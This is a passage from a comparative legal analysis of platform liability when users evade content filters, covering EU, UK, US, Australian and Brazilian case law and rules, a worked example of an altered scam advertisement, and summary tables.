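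In copyright, a known weakness in a filter can make a platform liable without a notice about each file. If a platform has known for a year that users get films past its matching system by cropping the picture, and has done nothing, the rightsholder has a good argument that the platform's measures are not credible. The standard is diligence, so a platform that keeps improving its system should not become liable merely because some altered copies get through.

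The CJEU left the facts to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), but thought YouTube's measures, including a notification button and content recognition software, appeared sufficient. The BGH was stricter in June 2022, holding that merely reactive tools, which help rightsholders find and report videos that are already online, are not enough. In the Cyando case, *uploaded III* (2022), the BGH confirmed that a host itself infringes copyright if it doesn't promptly block a work after the rightsholder's notice. The law firm SKW Schwarz points out that authors can now claim damages from such platforms, whereas previously they could usually obtain only an order to stop.

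*YouTube/Cyando* (Reda and Selinger, 2021) examines the two standards of knowledge in detail. The standards can't simply be merged, because the general one comes from the copyright concept of communication to the public, which has no equivalent in fraud law. A victim of coded investment offers could argue by analogy that a platform with a neglected filter is no longer neutral, but the Court's reasoning gives that argument little support. Even within copyright, the test's reach is unsettled. In July 2025 the BGH asked the CJEU whether the test also applies to content delivery networks, which store temporary copies of websites to speed up access (*I ZR 155/23*, 2025). For the largest content-sharing platforms, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive has largely replaced the test with a duty to make best efforts.

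### Altered copies

Courts can also order a host to prevent an infringement, even when the exemption protects it from damages. Article 6(4) of the DSA preserves this power, and victims of altered copies have had most of their success through such orders.

The main authority on equivalent posts is the CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). Facebook hadn't removed a defamatory comment about an Austrian politician when she asked, and a court in Vienna had ordered it to stop publishing her photograph with the same or equivalent words. The CJEU allowed such orders because otherwise people could easily get around them by changing a few words, and the victim would have to sue again each time. The order must specify what the host should look for, such as the person's name and the equivalent content. EU law doesn't prevent a court from giving an order worldwide effect.

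Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, observed that the judgment supports the long-standing argument that courts may order filtering for specific content. It also warned that such filters can threaten privacy and lawful speech. For example, a filter that finds a banned sentence will also find it in a news report about the case.

German courts have gone further, because they require a host to look for near-copies after a notice, before any court has ruled that the content is illegal:

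- Renate Künast, a German politician, sued Meta over a meme with a false quotation. In 2022 a Frankfurt court ordered Meta to find and delete posts with the same meaning itself, according to HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Meta argued that it lacked the technical means and that victims should search for copies and report them. The court disagreed.
- Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, sued Meta over manipulated videos in which he seemed to advertise weight-loss products. On 4 March 2025 the Frankfurt appeal court held that a host with notice of one such post must block equivalent ones without another notice (MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*). heise online's *Doctor wins in court* describes this as a much greater duty to combat deepfakes.
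- In January 2026 the Munich appeal court applied the same approach to fake profiles. OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026) concerned accounts that used a real person's name or photographs. After a suitable complaint, the platform must also stop identical or nearly identical accounts that appear later at other addresses.

The Frankfurt appeal court's definition of an equivalent post covers posts with identical text and image, and others that differ only slightly, according to SKW Schwarz, which represented Hirschhausen. The court's examples of slight differences were a different resolution, crop, colour filter or frame, and added captions that don't change the message. Perceptual hash matching is designed to find most of these, but a platform that uses only cryptographic matching would struggle to comply. Coded wording is largely outside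 the definition, because a moderator would have to work out what each new phrase means.

These rulings rarely produce money for the victim. Künast won €10,000 at first instance, but the appeal court overturned the award while upholding the order against Meta. If a platform disobeys such an order, a German court can fine it up to €250,000 per breach, and the fine goes to the state.

It is also uncertain whether the German approach is compatible with the ban on general monitoring. In the Vienna case, a judge had already found the comment illegal and described what Facebook had to look for, whereas under the German approach a platform that has only received a notice must decide both itself. The BGH suspended Künast's case in February 2025 to wait for the CJEU's ruling in *Russmedia* (Etteldorf 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes*). Künast's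 case was still pending in June 2026, when the law firm Loschelder (2026) expected *Russmedia* to affect it directly.

### Personal data after Russmedia

In August 2018 an anonymous user posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award, reasoning that Russmedia was only a host (SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*).

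On 2 December 2025 the CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace operator is a controller of the personal data in users' advertisements and so shares responsibility for that data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publishing advertisements, the operator must identify those that contain sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies (PwC's *ECJ*). False data can be sensitive too. The operator must also take security measures against copying and redistribution, as Mondaq notes.

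Neither the hosting exemption nor the ban on general monitoring protects an operator that breaches these duties. So although removing the advertisement within an hour would normally have secured the exemption, it was no defence to these claims. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the same reasoning applies to Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the DSA.

The GDPR also makes proof easier for claimants. Article 82 entitles a person to compensation for damage from a breach of the regulation unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from the Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. If courts apply this rule to a marketplace's checks, a company whose checks people evaded would have to prove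 that they were adequate, and records of a known weakness would make this harder.

Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches beyond marketplaces. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, analyses how the GDPR's duties fit with intermediary immunity and what steps could satisfy those duties. Taylor Wessing thinks that many social networks could be controllers of data in users' posts, including non-sensitive data. A LexBlog commentary urges caution because the case involved a marketplace, sensitive data and a severe invasion of privacy. The narrower reading seems safer for the duty to check before publication, which the Court tied to sensitive data, but the finding that the hosting exemption cannot displace the GDPR is general.

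For scam advertisements, the judgment helps the person whose face the fraudster used. A person's face and name are personal data but usually not sensitive, so a fake investment tip would probably not trigger the checks, although a fake claim that the person takes a diabetes drug would. A reader who loses money has no claim of this kind, because the advertisement didn't contain her data.

### Compensation for breaches of the DSA

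The right to compensation in Article 54 of the DSA covers "any damage or loss" that a provider's breach causes. An earlier draft discussed by the European Parliament and Council covered only "direct" damage or loss.

A claimant must be a user of the service. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that non-users harmed by illegal content cannot claim under Article 54. It also suggests limiting claims to duties that concern users, which might exclude the duty to mitigate systemic risks under Article 35. The wording of Article 54 does not contain that limit, but a court could accept it, and Article 35 is the duty that a neglected filter most obviously breaches.

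The hosting exemption creates a further difficulty, because Recital 121 describes the right to compensation as "without prejudice" to it. A platform sued over a post it missed will argue that the claim would make it liable for the post itself, which Article 6 rules out. The claimant will argue that she is suing over the platform's own conduct, and that the DSA treats due diligence duties separately from liability for content. Her argument is better, because otherwise Article 54 would be nearly useless against defective moderation, but a court would still have to accept it.

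A claimant deceived by an advertisement must also prove causation, which the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes as the link between the platform's failure to act and the damage. The law firm Reed Smith states the test as whether the loss would have occurred if the provider had complied. If attackers evaded a filter, the claimant must identify a measure that the law required and show that it would have stopped the advertisement.

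The network's records show that it held back its finished review rule from 14 September to 1 October 2026, and that the rule then stopped 76% of coded offers. A user deceived by an offer posted on 20September, while the rule was held back, could argue that the rule would probably have stopped it. In Ireland, a claimant must show that something is more likely than not, so 76% should be enough. A German judge must generally be convinced to a degree close to practical certainty, so the same figure might not be enough.

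A user deceived on 10 September, before the rule was ready, would have to base her claim on a different measure. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 would have caught only 40% of coded offers, too few under either standard. A threshold of 0.50 would have caught 70% but also removed 120,000 lawful posts a month, and a court is unlikely to hold that the DSA required that. The network could also argue that she might have fallen for one of the coded offers that the lower threshold would still have missed.

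Most of this evidence is in the company's files. A Commission decision could make a case much easier, because national courts must avoid rulings that conflict with it. If the Commission confirms its provisional findings on Meta's scam advertisements, users would no longer have to prove the breach, but they would still have to prove that it caused their losses.

So far, users have mostly relied on the DSA in court to challenge how platforms treated their accounts. In 2024, for example, an Amsterdam court found that X had restricted a user's account without properly explaining why. No court appears to have awarded damages under Article 54 for content that a filter missed.

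### Payment fraud and defective software

The European Parliament and Council agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under it, a bank or other payment provider that has refunded a defrauded customer can recover money from an online platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rules apply only after a transition period, so they won't cover the 2026 losses in the running example.

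Under these rules, too, liability depends on whether the platform had learned about the fraudulent content, so knowing of a weakness in its moderation system is not enough. But banks are better placed than victims to tell the platform about such content. A bank that hears from three customers about the same advertisement can report it the same day, keep proof of the report, and claim for every customer who paid afterwards. It can also afford to sue, unlike most people who have lost €8,000.

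The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A fraud classifier sold to platforms is therefore very likely a product. Older software can also come under the new rules if an update substantially changes it, so a retrained model delivered in January 2027 might be covered.

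The directive won't help most victims of evasion because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes pure financial loss, such as money sent to a fraudster. A more plausible claimant is a teenager who develops a recognised psychiatric illness after disguised self-harm videos get past a filter. Her lawyers would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a filter to catch everything. A manufacturer that knew of a serious gap and supplied no update would be in a weaker position. The platform might also argue that the video, not the software, caused the harm and that Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects it. Courts have not yet ruled on that argument under the new directive.

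### Claims in the UK

The Online Safety Act doesn't give individuals a general right to sue over a breach of its safety duties. Under English law, breach of a statutory duty supports a private claim only if Parliament intended to create one. In *X (Minors) v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995), the House of Lords explained that Parliament normally did not intend this if the statute provides another means of enforcement. The Act provides an elaborate one through Ofcom's penalties. It requires Category 1 services to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the service removes their content in breach of its terms, but it has no matching provision for people harmed by content that stays up.

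For the remaining claims, the UK has its own hosting exemption in regulation 19 of the Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002. A host can lose it through the same two kinds of knowledge as under the DSA, but keeps it by acting quickly once it has that knowledge. British courts may consider *YouTube and Cyando* and *Russmedia*, but are not bound by CJEU judgments given after 2020.

The most obvious claim for a fraud victim, negligence, is probably hopeless. English law rarely makes anyone liable for failing to stop a third party's wrongdoing, or for purely financial loss, unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant. A platform that only publishes general safety advice has probably not done so, and knowing about the danger is not enough. A contract claim depends on the platform's terms, which seldom promise that users will see no scams.

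People whose identity a scammer uses have better options, including claims for defamation, breach of data protection law and misuse of private information. Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 normally prevents defamation claims against anyone except the author, editor or publisher, but it allows them if suing those people isn't reasonably practicable, which is usually the case with anonymous scammers. In 2018 Martin Lewis, who runs a consumer finance website, sued Facebook for defamation over scam advertisements that used his face. He complained, among other things, that new ones kept appearing after he reported the old ones. No court ruled on the claim because Facebook settled in January 2019, agreeing to give £3 million to a Citizens Advice anti-scam project and to create a tool for reporting scam advertisements.

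A British fraud victim's best chance of getting her money back is through her bank. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most people deceived into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and they may deduct up to £100. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. The scheme doesn't give the firms a claim against a platform that carried the fraudulent advertisement.

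### One altered advertisement

Suppose a Dutch television presenter tells the social network on a Monday that a paid advertisement uses a manipulated video of her to promote a fake investment. The network removes the advertisement within two hours and adds its hash to a blocklist. The fraudster crops the video, changes the caption and submits it from a new account. The new hash differs from the old one by 36 bits, which exceeds the matching limit of 30, so the software approves the advertisement on Wednesday. On Thursday two retired teachers see it and send money to the fraudster, €8,000 from Utrecht and £8,000 from Leeds. The network had recorded in January that altered copies differing by 33 to 38 bits were getting through, and it had left the limit unchanged.

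| Route | Claimant | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for the advertisement itself, EU | Utrecht teacher | Nobody had reported the altered copy | Fails, unless a person at the network reviewed it |
| Order against near-copies, in a German court | Presenter | The copy must carry the same message | Succeeds, but brings no damages |
| GDPR | Presenter | Her data are not sensitive | Uncertain |
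| Copyright | Broadcaster that owns the original footage | Proving that the network's technology was inadequate | Arguable |
| DSA Article 54 | Utrecht teacher | Whether Article 35 gives her a claim | Uncertain, but causation is strong |
| EU payment rules, once they apply | Utrecht teacher's bank, if it refunds her | Whether the report of the first copy covers the second | Uncertain |
| Product liability | Either teacher | Her loss is purely financial | Fails |
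| OSA | Leeds teacher | No private right to sue | Fails |
| Negligence, UK | Leeds teacher | No duty to protect her from a third party | Very probably fails |
| Defamation, UK | Presenter, if known in the UK | Proving serious harm to her reputation there | Possible |
| UK bank refund scheme | Leeds teacher | Showing that she was not grossly negligent | Recovers at least £7,900 |

Causation is much easier to prove here than with coded wording. Nobody can be sure that a better classifier would have caught a particular coded post, but anyone with the two hashes can calculate that a limit of 40 would have caught this copy. The network could reply that the fraudster would have altered the video further. A stronger argument is that a higher limit would have blocked too many lawful videos, but the network can make it only if it tested that limit before deciding to keep the old one.

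The teachers would have a stronger case if someone had reported the second advertisement on Wednesday afternoon and the network had left it up until Friday. The network would then have known about the advertisement that deceived them and failed to act quickly, so it would lose the exemption in both the EU and the UK. The Leeds teacher would still need a duty of care that English law probably doesn't recognise. The Utrecht teacher could argue that the network had breached its Article 16 duty to handle the report on time, which is a stronger basis for an Article 54 claim than the matching limit.

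## Liability and duties in the United States, Australia and Brazil

Suppose the altered advertisement also reached a retired teacher in Ohio, who sent the fraudster $8,000. In the EU and the UK, a host loses its exemption if it ignores a report about a specific post. In the United States it usually keeps its protection, so the teacher would probably have no claim against the network over the advertisement, even if the network had ignored a report about it for days.

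### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it partly in response to a New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because Prodigy screened its message boards. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

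In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even after it has been notified of a harmful post. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing and had listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained, but more posts followed. The court held that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, so Section 230 barred his negligence claim. It also reasoned that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever drew a complaint, and would discourage them from screening posts because screening would alert them to more material they could be liable for.

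In the United States, lawsuits over inadequate filters usually fail because Section 230 generally bars claims that a platform should have kept a post off its service. How long the platform had known about the gap makes little difference. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

### General knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

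A claimant who gets past Section 230 still has to show that the platform did something wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services and had done too little to remove the group.

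The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted, for the sake of argument, that the companies knew the group used their services. But their recommendation systems treated its posts like anyone else's, and the relatives identified no link between the services and this particular attack. The Court compared the companies to telephone and email providers, whose services criminals also use. Failing to remove users is not assistance unless the law already imposes a duty to remove them, and the Court found no such duty.

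The judgment in Twitter v. Taamneh leaves room for claims against a company that gives a wrongdoer unusual or deliberate help. Meta reportedly charged suspected fraudsters higher prices, which goes further than anything Twitter did for Islamic State and would help a claimant argue that Meta aided a fraud. The claimant would still have to overcome Section 230.

### Promises, design and recommendations

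Since 2024, federal appeal courts have allowed several claims that rest on the platform's own conduct. *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) concerned an app for sending anonymous messages on Snapchat. Yolo had promised users that it would ban harassers and reveal who they were. Carson Bride, who was 16, received abusive messages, searched for a way to find out who had sent them, and died by suicide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, let the misrepresentation claims proceed because Yolo had made the promise itself. It dismissed the claims that the app's anonymous design was defective because it saw them as an attempt to hold Yolo responsible for users' messages.

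In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two Facebook users who lost money to fraudulent advertisers argued that Meta's terms of service promised action against such conduct. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim but not their contract claims, because a duty to keep a promise does not depend on being a publisher. The court did not decide whether Meta had broken a promise, and a company can protect itself from such contract claims by promising less in its terms.

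The third case, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), goes further. TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died imitating it. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew the challenge was killing children and kept recommending it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that an unprompted recommendation is TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 does not protect it. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated curated feeds as expression. In 2025, however, the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred claims over the algorithms that allegedly helped radicalise the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

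A claimant suing over advertisements can also point to the tools the platform supplies. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his image. In 2024 a California judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset under Section 230, because Meta's advertising software may have helped to create the content.

The teacher in Ohio would have her strongest case if the network had broken a promise to its users. If it had told them that it stopped 99% of scams while its own random sample showed 70%, the sample would be her main evidence that the statement was false. But she would normally also have to show that she had relied on the statement, and few people read a platform's safety statistics before clicking on an advertisement.

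### The 2026 trials

State attorneys general have an easier task because consumer protection laws often let them seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that anyone relied on them. New Mexico has won twice against Meta this way. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its apps and putting young people at risk of sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). It also required safeguards such as age verification and time limits. Known failures were part of the state's case because it had to show that the risks were worse than Meta told the public.

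They were even more prominent in the second case, although it began with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political advertising. Jurors considered statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in five categories, three of which concerned moderation: misinformation, hate speech and the equal enforcement of Facebook's community standards. According to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026), the jurors found about 43.9 million wilful violations across all five categories. More than 18.1 million of these related to Meta's response to Cambridge Analytica, so the case was not mainly about moderation.

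On 21 October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Under this approach, an internal warning about a weak system becomes evidence that the public statement was wilfully false.

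The penalty is large because of how the jury counted violations. On some counts it found 2.1 million, roughly one for each resident of New Mexico, whether or not they used Facebook. At the judge's rate of about $570 per violation, each of those counts adds about $1.2 billion. The total penalty is about twice the largest fine the European Commission could impose on Meta under the DSA.

Meta argues that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements, and that the penalty is unconstitutionally excessive. Its lawyers also dispute whether the law covers residents who weren't on Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That objection seems serious, and a higher court that accepted it could cut the count sharply. New Mexico's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years.

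Two other outcomes had less to do with moderation:

- In August, Meta settled child safety claims by 52 state and territorial attorneys general in the middle of a trial. The law firm article by Davy (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, puts the deal at $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on whether competitors adopt similar measures. ABC News' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) gives up to $18 billion. The main measures are daily usage limits, age checks, breaks in endless scrolling and parental controls. None of these sets a standard for detecting harmful posts.
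- In a private case in California, a jury awarded a young woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. Her claim was about addictive design, and her lawyers did not have to show that any particular post should have come down.

### Limits on compulsory disclosure

American states can more easily punish companies for false statements about their moderation than require them to disclose how they moderate. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, including figures on the posts they acted on. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

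The court reasoned that a company cannot report how much hate speech it removes without taking a position on what hate speech is. Requiring the report therefore compels speech on a controversial subject, which a state may do only for a compelling reason and by narrow means. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce those parts of the law, but the duty to publish terms of service remained in force.

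A rule requiring companies to publish recall for fraud or child sexual abuse images might fare better, because criminal law defines both and a company would not need to take a position on a disputed issue. No appeal court has decided this. A rule like Article 15 of the DSA, which covers every kind of moderation, would be much harder to enact in the United States.

Together with the New Mexico verdicts, this gives companies a reason to disclose little, since a platform that publishes no catch rate cannot be accused of misstating one. However, American lawyers can also read the network's DSA reports, and an attorney general could compare a published figure of 99% with internal documents obtained in a lawsuit.

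### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal duty to remove content is in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies.

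The word "identical" makes evasion possible. On the natural reading, a cropped or recoloured copy is not identical, so a platform could comply by using cryptographic matching alone. The victim would have to find the altered copy and send a new request, and the platform would then have another 48 hours. An abuser who posted a new version every two days could keep the picture online continuously without the platform missing a deadline. German courts and Ofcom's new hash matching measure both set a higher standard.

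Platforms may do more than the Act requires. It protects those that remove images in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful, so a company risks little by using perceptual matching. In its consumer advice, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells victims that platforms must take down "copies of the images", without the word "identical", so they may expect more than the statute gives them.

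The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. Enforcement began with letters urging a dozen websites to comply, which the FTC announced on 20 May, according to Newsroom America. In September the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its rule on impersonation scams to cover advertising optimisation, the software that decides who sees an advertisement. Such a change could reach scam advertisements like the presenter's by regulating how the platform distributes them.

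### Australia's transparency notices

Australia relies more on a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the government has published Basic Online Safety Expectations, which describe how services should protect users. eSafety cannot enforce these expectations directly, according to a press release on Medianet (2025). But it can require companies to report on how they meet them, once or at regular intervals, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

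In July 2024 eSafety sent such notices to eight companies about child sexual abuse, grooming and sexual extortion, in which offenders threaten to share intimate images. According to Medianet (2026), the second report found that companies did too little to detect live abuse in video calls and newly created material. The third report, published in July 2026, covers the second half of 2025 and criticises companies for serious gaps in their use of language analysis, which could recognise the scripts that extortionists reuse.

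The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said her office had in several cases given platforms evidence of the abuse "with clear guidance on how to stem" it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*). The platforms therefore knew of the weakness, and the consequence was a critical public report. By contrast, eSafety fined X A$610,500 in 2023 and Telegram A$957,780 in 2025, both for failing to answer notices properly or on time. Under this system, a company that answers promptly and admits that its detection is poor is in a safer position than one that answers late.

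Other Australian rules are stricter. Enforceable industry codes and standards require many services to detect known child sexual abuse material, which involves hash matching but not language analysis. The Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in 2025, will require businesses in designated sectors to act on information about scams and will let victims seek compensation from businesses that fail to. If the network were covered, it would have to act on information like the vendor's letter about coded investment offers.

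### Under-16 accounts and circumvention

Australia's clearest duty to counter evasion comes from its age limit for social media accounts. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. The Australian Government says the regulator's guidance calls for platforms to address attempts at circumvention proactively and to keep monitoring and improving their systems. Neither the DSA nor the UK's Online Safety Act is this explicit about circumvention. But AEI notes that the guidance prescribes no method and sets no minimum accuracy.

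Compliance looks poor. The government reported in March 2026 that seven in ten underage children still had accounts on the largest platforms. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* describes a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, in which 42.1% had an account on a restricted platform, down from 52.4% before the rule. The government's figure is probably higher because it counts only children who already had accounts. The survey also found that 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, but the rule doesn't cover children who watch videos without an account.

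ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites a British Medical Journal study in which 85% of a group aged 12 to 17 kept using restricted platforms. This widely quoted figure doesn't measure evasion alone, because the group included 16- and 17-year-olds, who were allowed to use the platforms.

Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts and uses AI to look for clues to age in posts and captions. Like other removal totals, this figure doesn't show how many accounts remain. Not all the remaining children were evading controls, either. eSafety found that most underage users had kept their accounts or opened new ones without difficulty, mainly because platforms lacked effective age checks, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.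 A court would find it easier to fault a platform for lacking a check than for using one that children had learned to defeat.

The Australian government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let eSafety demand documents from platforms and the firms that check ages for them (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). InternetUA reports a new maximum of A$109.2 million, while ABC News was still reporting the old one in November. The lower maximum will probably apply to breaches before the change.

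As of 20 October, eSafety was preparing a Federal Court case against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Two days later, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a class action. In early November, the High Court heard two challenges to the age rule, one from a rights group and one from Reddit. If either succeeds, the Federal Court may never have to decide what counts as reasonable steps against circumvention.

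### Brazil and systemic failure

Brazil used to protect platforms almost as strongly as the United States does. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, a platform was normally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held, by eight votes to three, that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights enough. One of the two cases before the court concerned a fake Facebook profile in a woman's name.

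The Court replaced the rule with several others, which apply until Congress legislates:

- For most illegal content, and for fake accounts, a platform can be liable if it doesn't act after a private notice.
- For defamation and similar offences, a court order is still necessary. Once a court has ruled against a post, platforms must remove identical copies after a simple notice.
- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution by bots, the platform is presumed liable even without notice. It escapes if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
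- For a closed list of serious crimes, the platform is liable for a "systemic failure" to prevent or remove the content. The list includes terrorism, incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse, human trafficking and attacks on democracy.

A systemic failure means that the platform did not take adequate measures, which the Court defines as those offering the highest level of safety the state of the art allows for that kind of activity. A single illegal post that gets through does not prove a systemic failure, though the platform must still remove it after notice. The Court also ruled out strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

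Of the three countries, only Brazil allows a known weakness in moderation to be, in itself, the main ground of a claim for damages. Suppose a social network finds that altered copies of listed abuse images differ from the originals by more than its matching limit allows, and does nothing for five months although perceptual matching with a higher limit is available. A Brazilian victim could argue that the network fell short of the state of the art and that the copies were not an isolated failure. If only one altered copy had got through before anyone noticed the pattern, she would have to base her claim on a notice to the network.

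The same network would be treated differently over coded investment offers, because fraud isn't on the list. Offers in ordinary posts would fall under the notice rule, and the network's knowledge of the pattern would count for much less. For paid advertisements, the network would have to prove its diligence, which would be very difficult if a file showed that it had held back a finished control for an advertising campaign. A Brazilian victim of the altered video of the presenter would therefore start with a stronger claim than any of the three teachers.

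The Court did not say what share of unlawful posts a platform must catch, and the standard of "the highest level of safety" could push platforms towards filters that remove many lawful posts, a danger the EU's top court tried to limit in *Poland*. A user who gets a removed post restored in court cannot claim compensation from the platform, which gives platforms a financial incentive to remove posts. The ruling binds lower courts, but they must still decide how many missed posts make a failure systemic and what evidence a victim can offer without access to the company's files. A separate law on protecting children online, in force since March 2026, adds fines of up to R$50 million per breach.

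### Where a known weakness counts

The table includes the EU and the UK for comparison.

| Place and subject | Does a known weakness matter? | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: moderation generally | Rarely by itself; it can prove that a public statement was false | State attorneys general; users who relied on a promise | Civil penalties, such as New Mexico's $25 billion, or damages |
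| US: intimate images | Hardly; the duty starts with a request about a specific image | The FTC | Civil penalties |
| Australia: moderation generally | Yes, as something a company must report when asked | eSafety | Public criticism; fines for not answering properly |
| Australia: under-16 accounts | Yes; platforms must take reasonable steps against circumvention | eSafety, through the Federal Court | Fines of up to A$49.5 million, or about twice that for later breaches |
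| Brazil: listed serious crimes | Yes; it is evidence of systemic failure | People harmed by the content | Damages |
| Brazil: paid advertisements | Yes; it makes diligence harder to prove | People harmed by the advertisement | Damages |
| EU: very large platforms | Yes, under the duties to assess and mitigate risks | The Commission; possibly users, under Article 54 | Fines of up to 6% of turnover; possibly damages |
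| UK: regulated services | Yes, under the duties to assess risks and take proportionate measures | Ofcom | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater |
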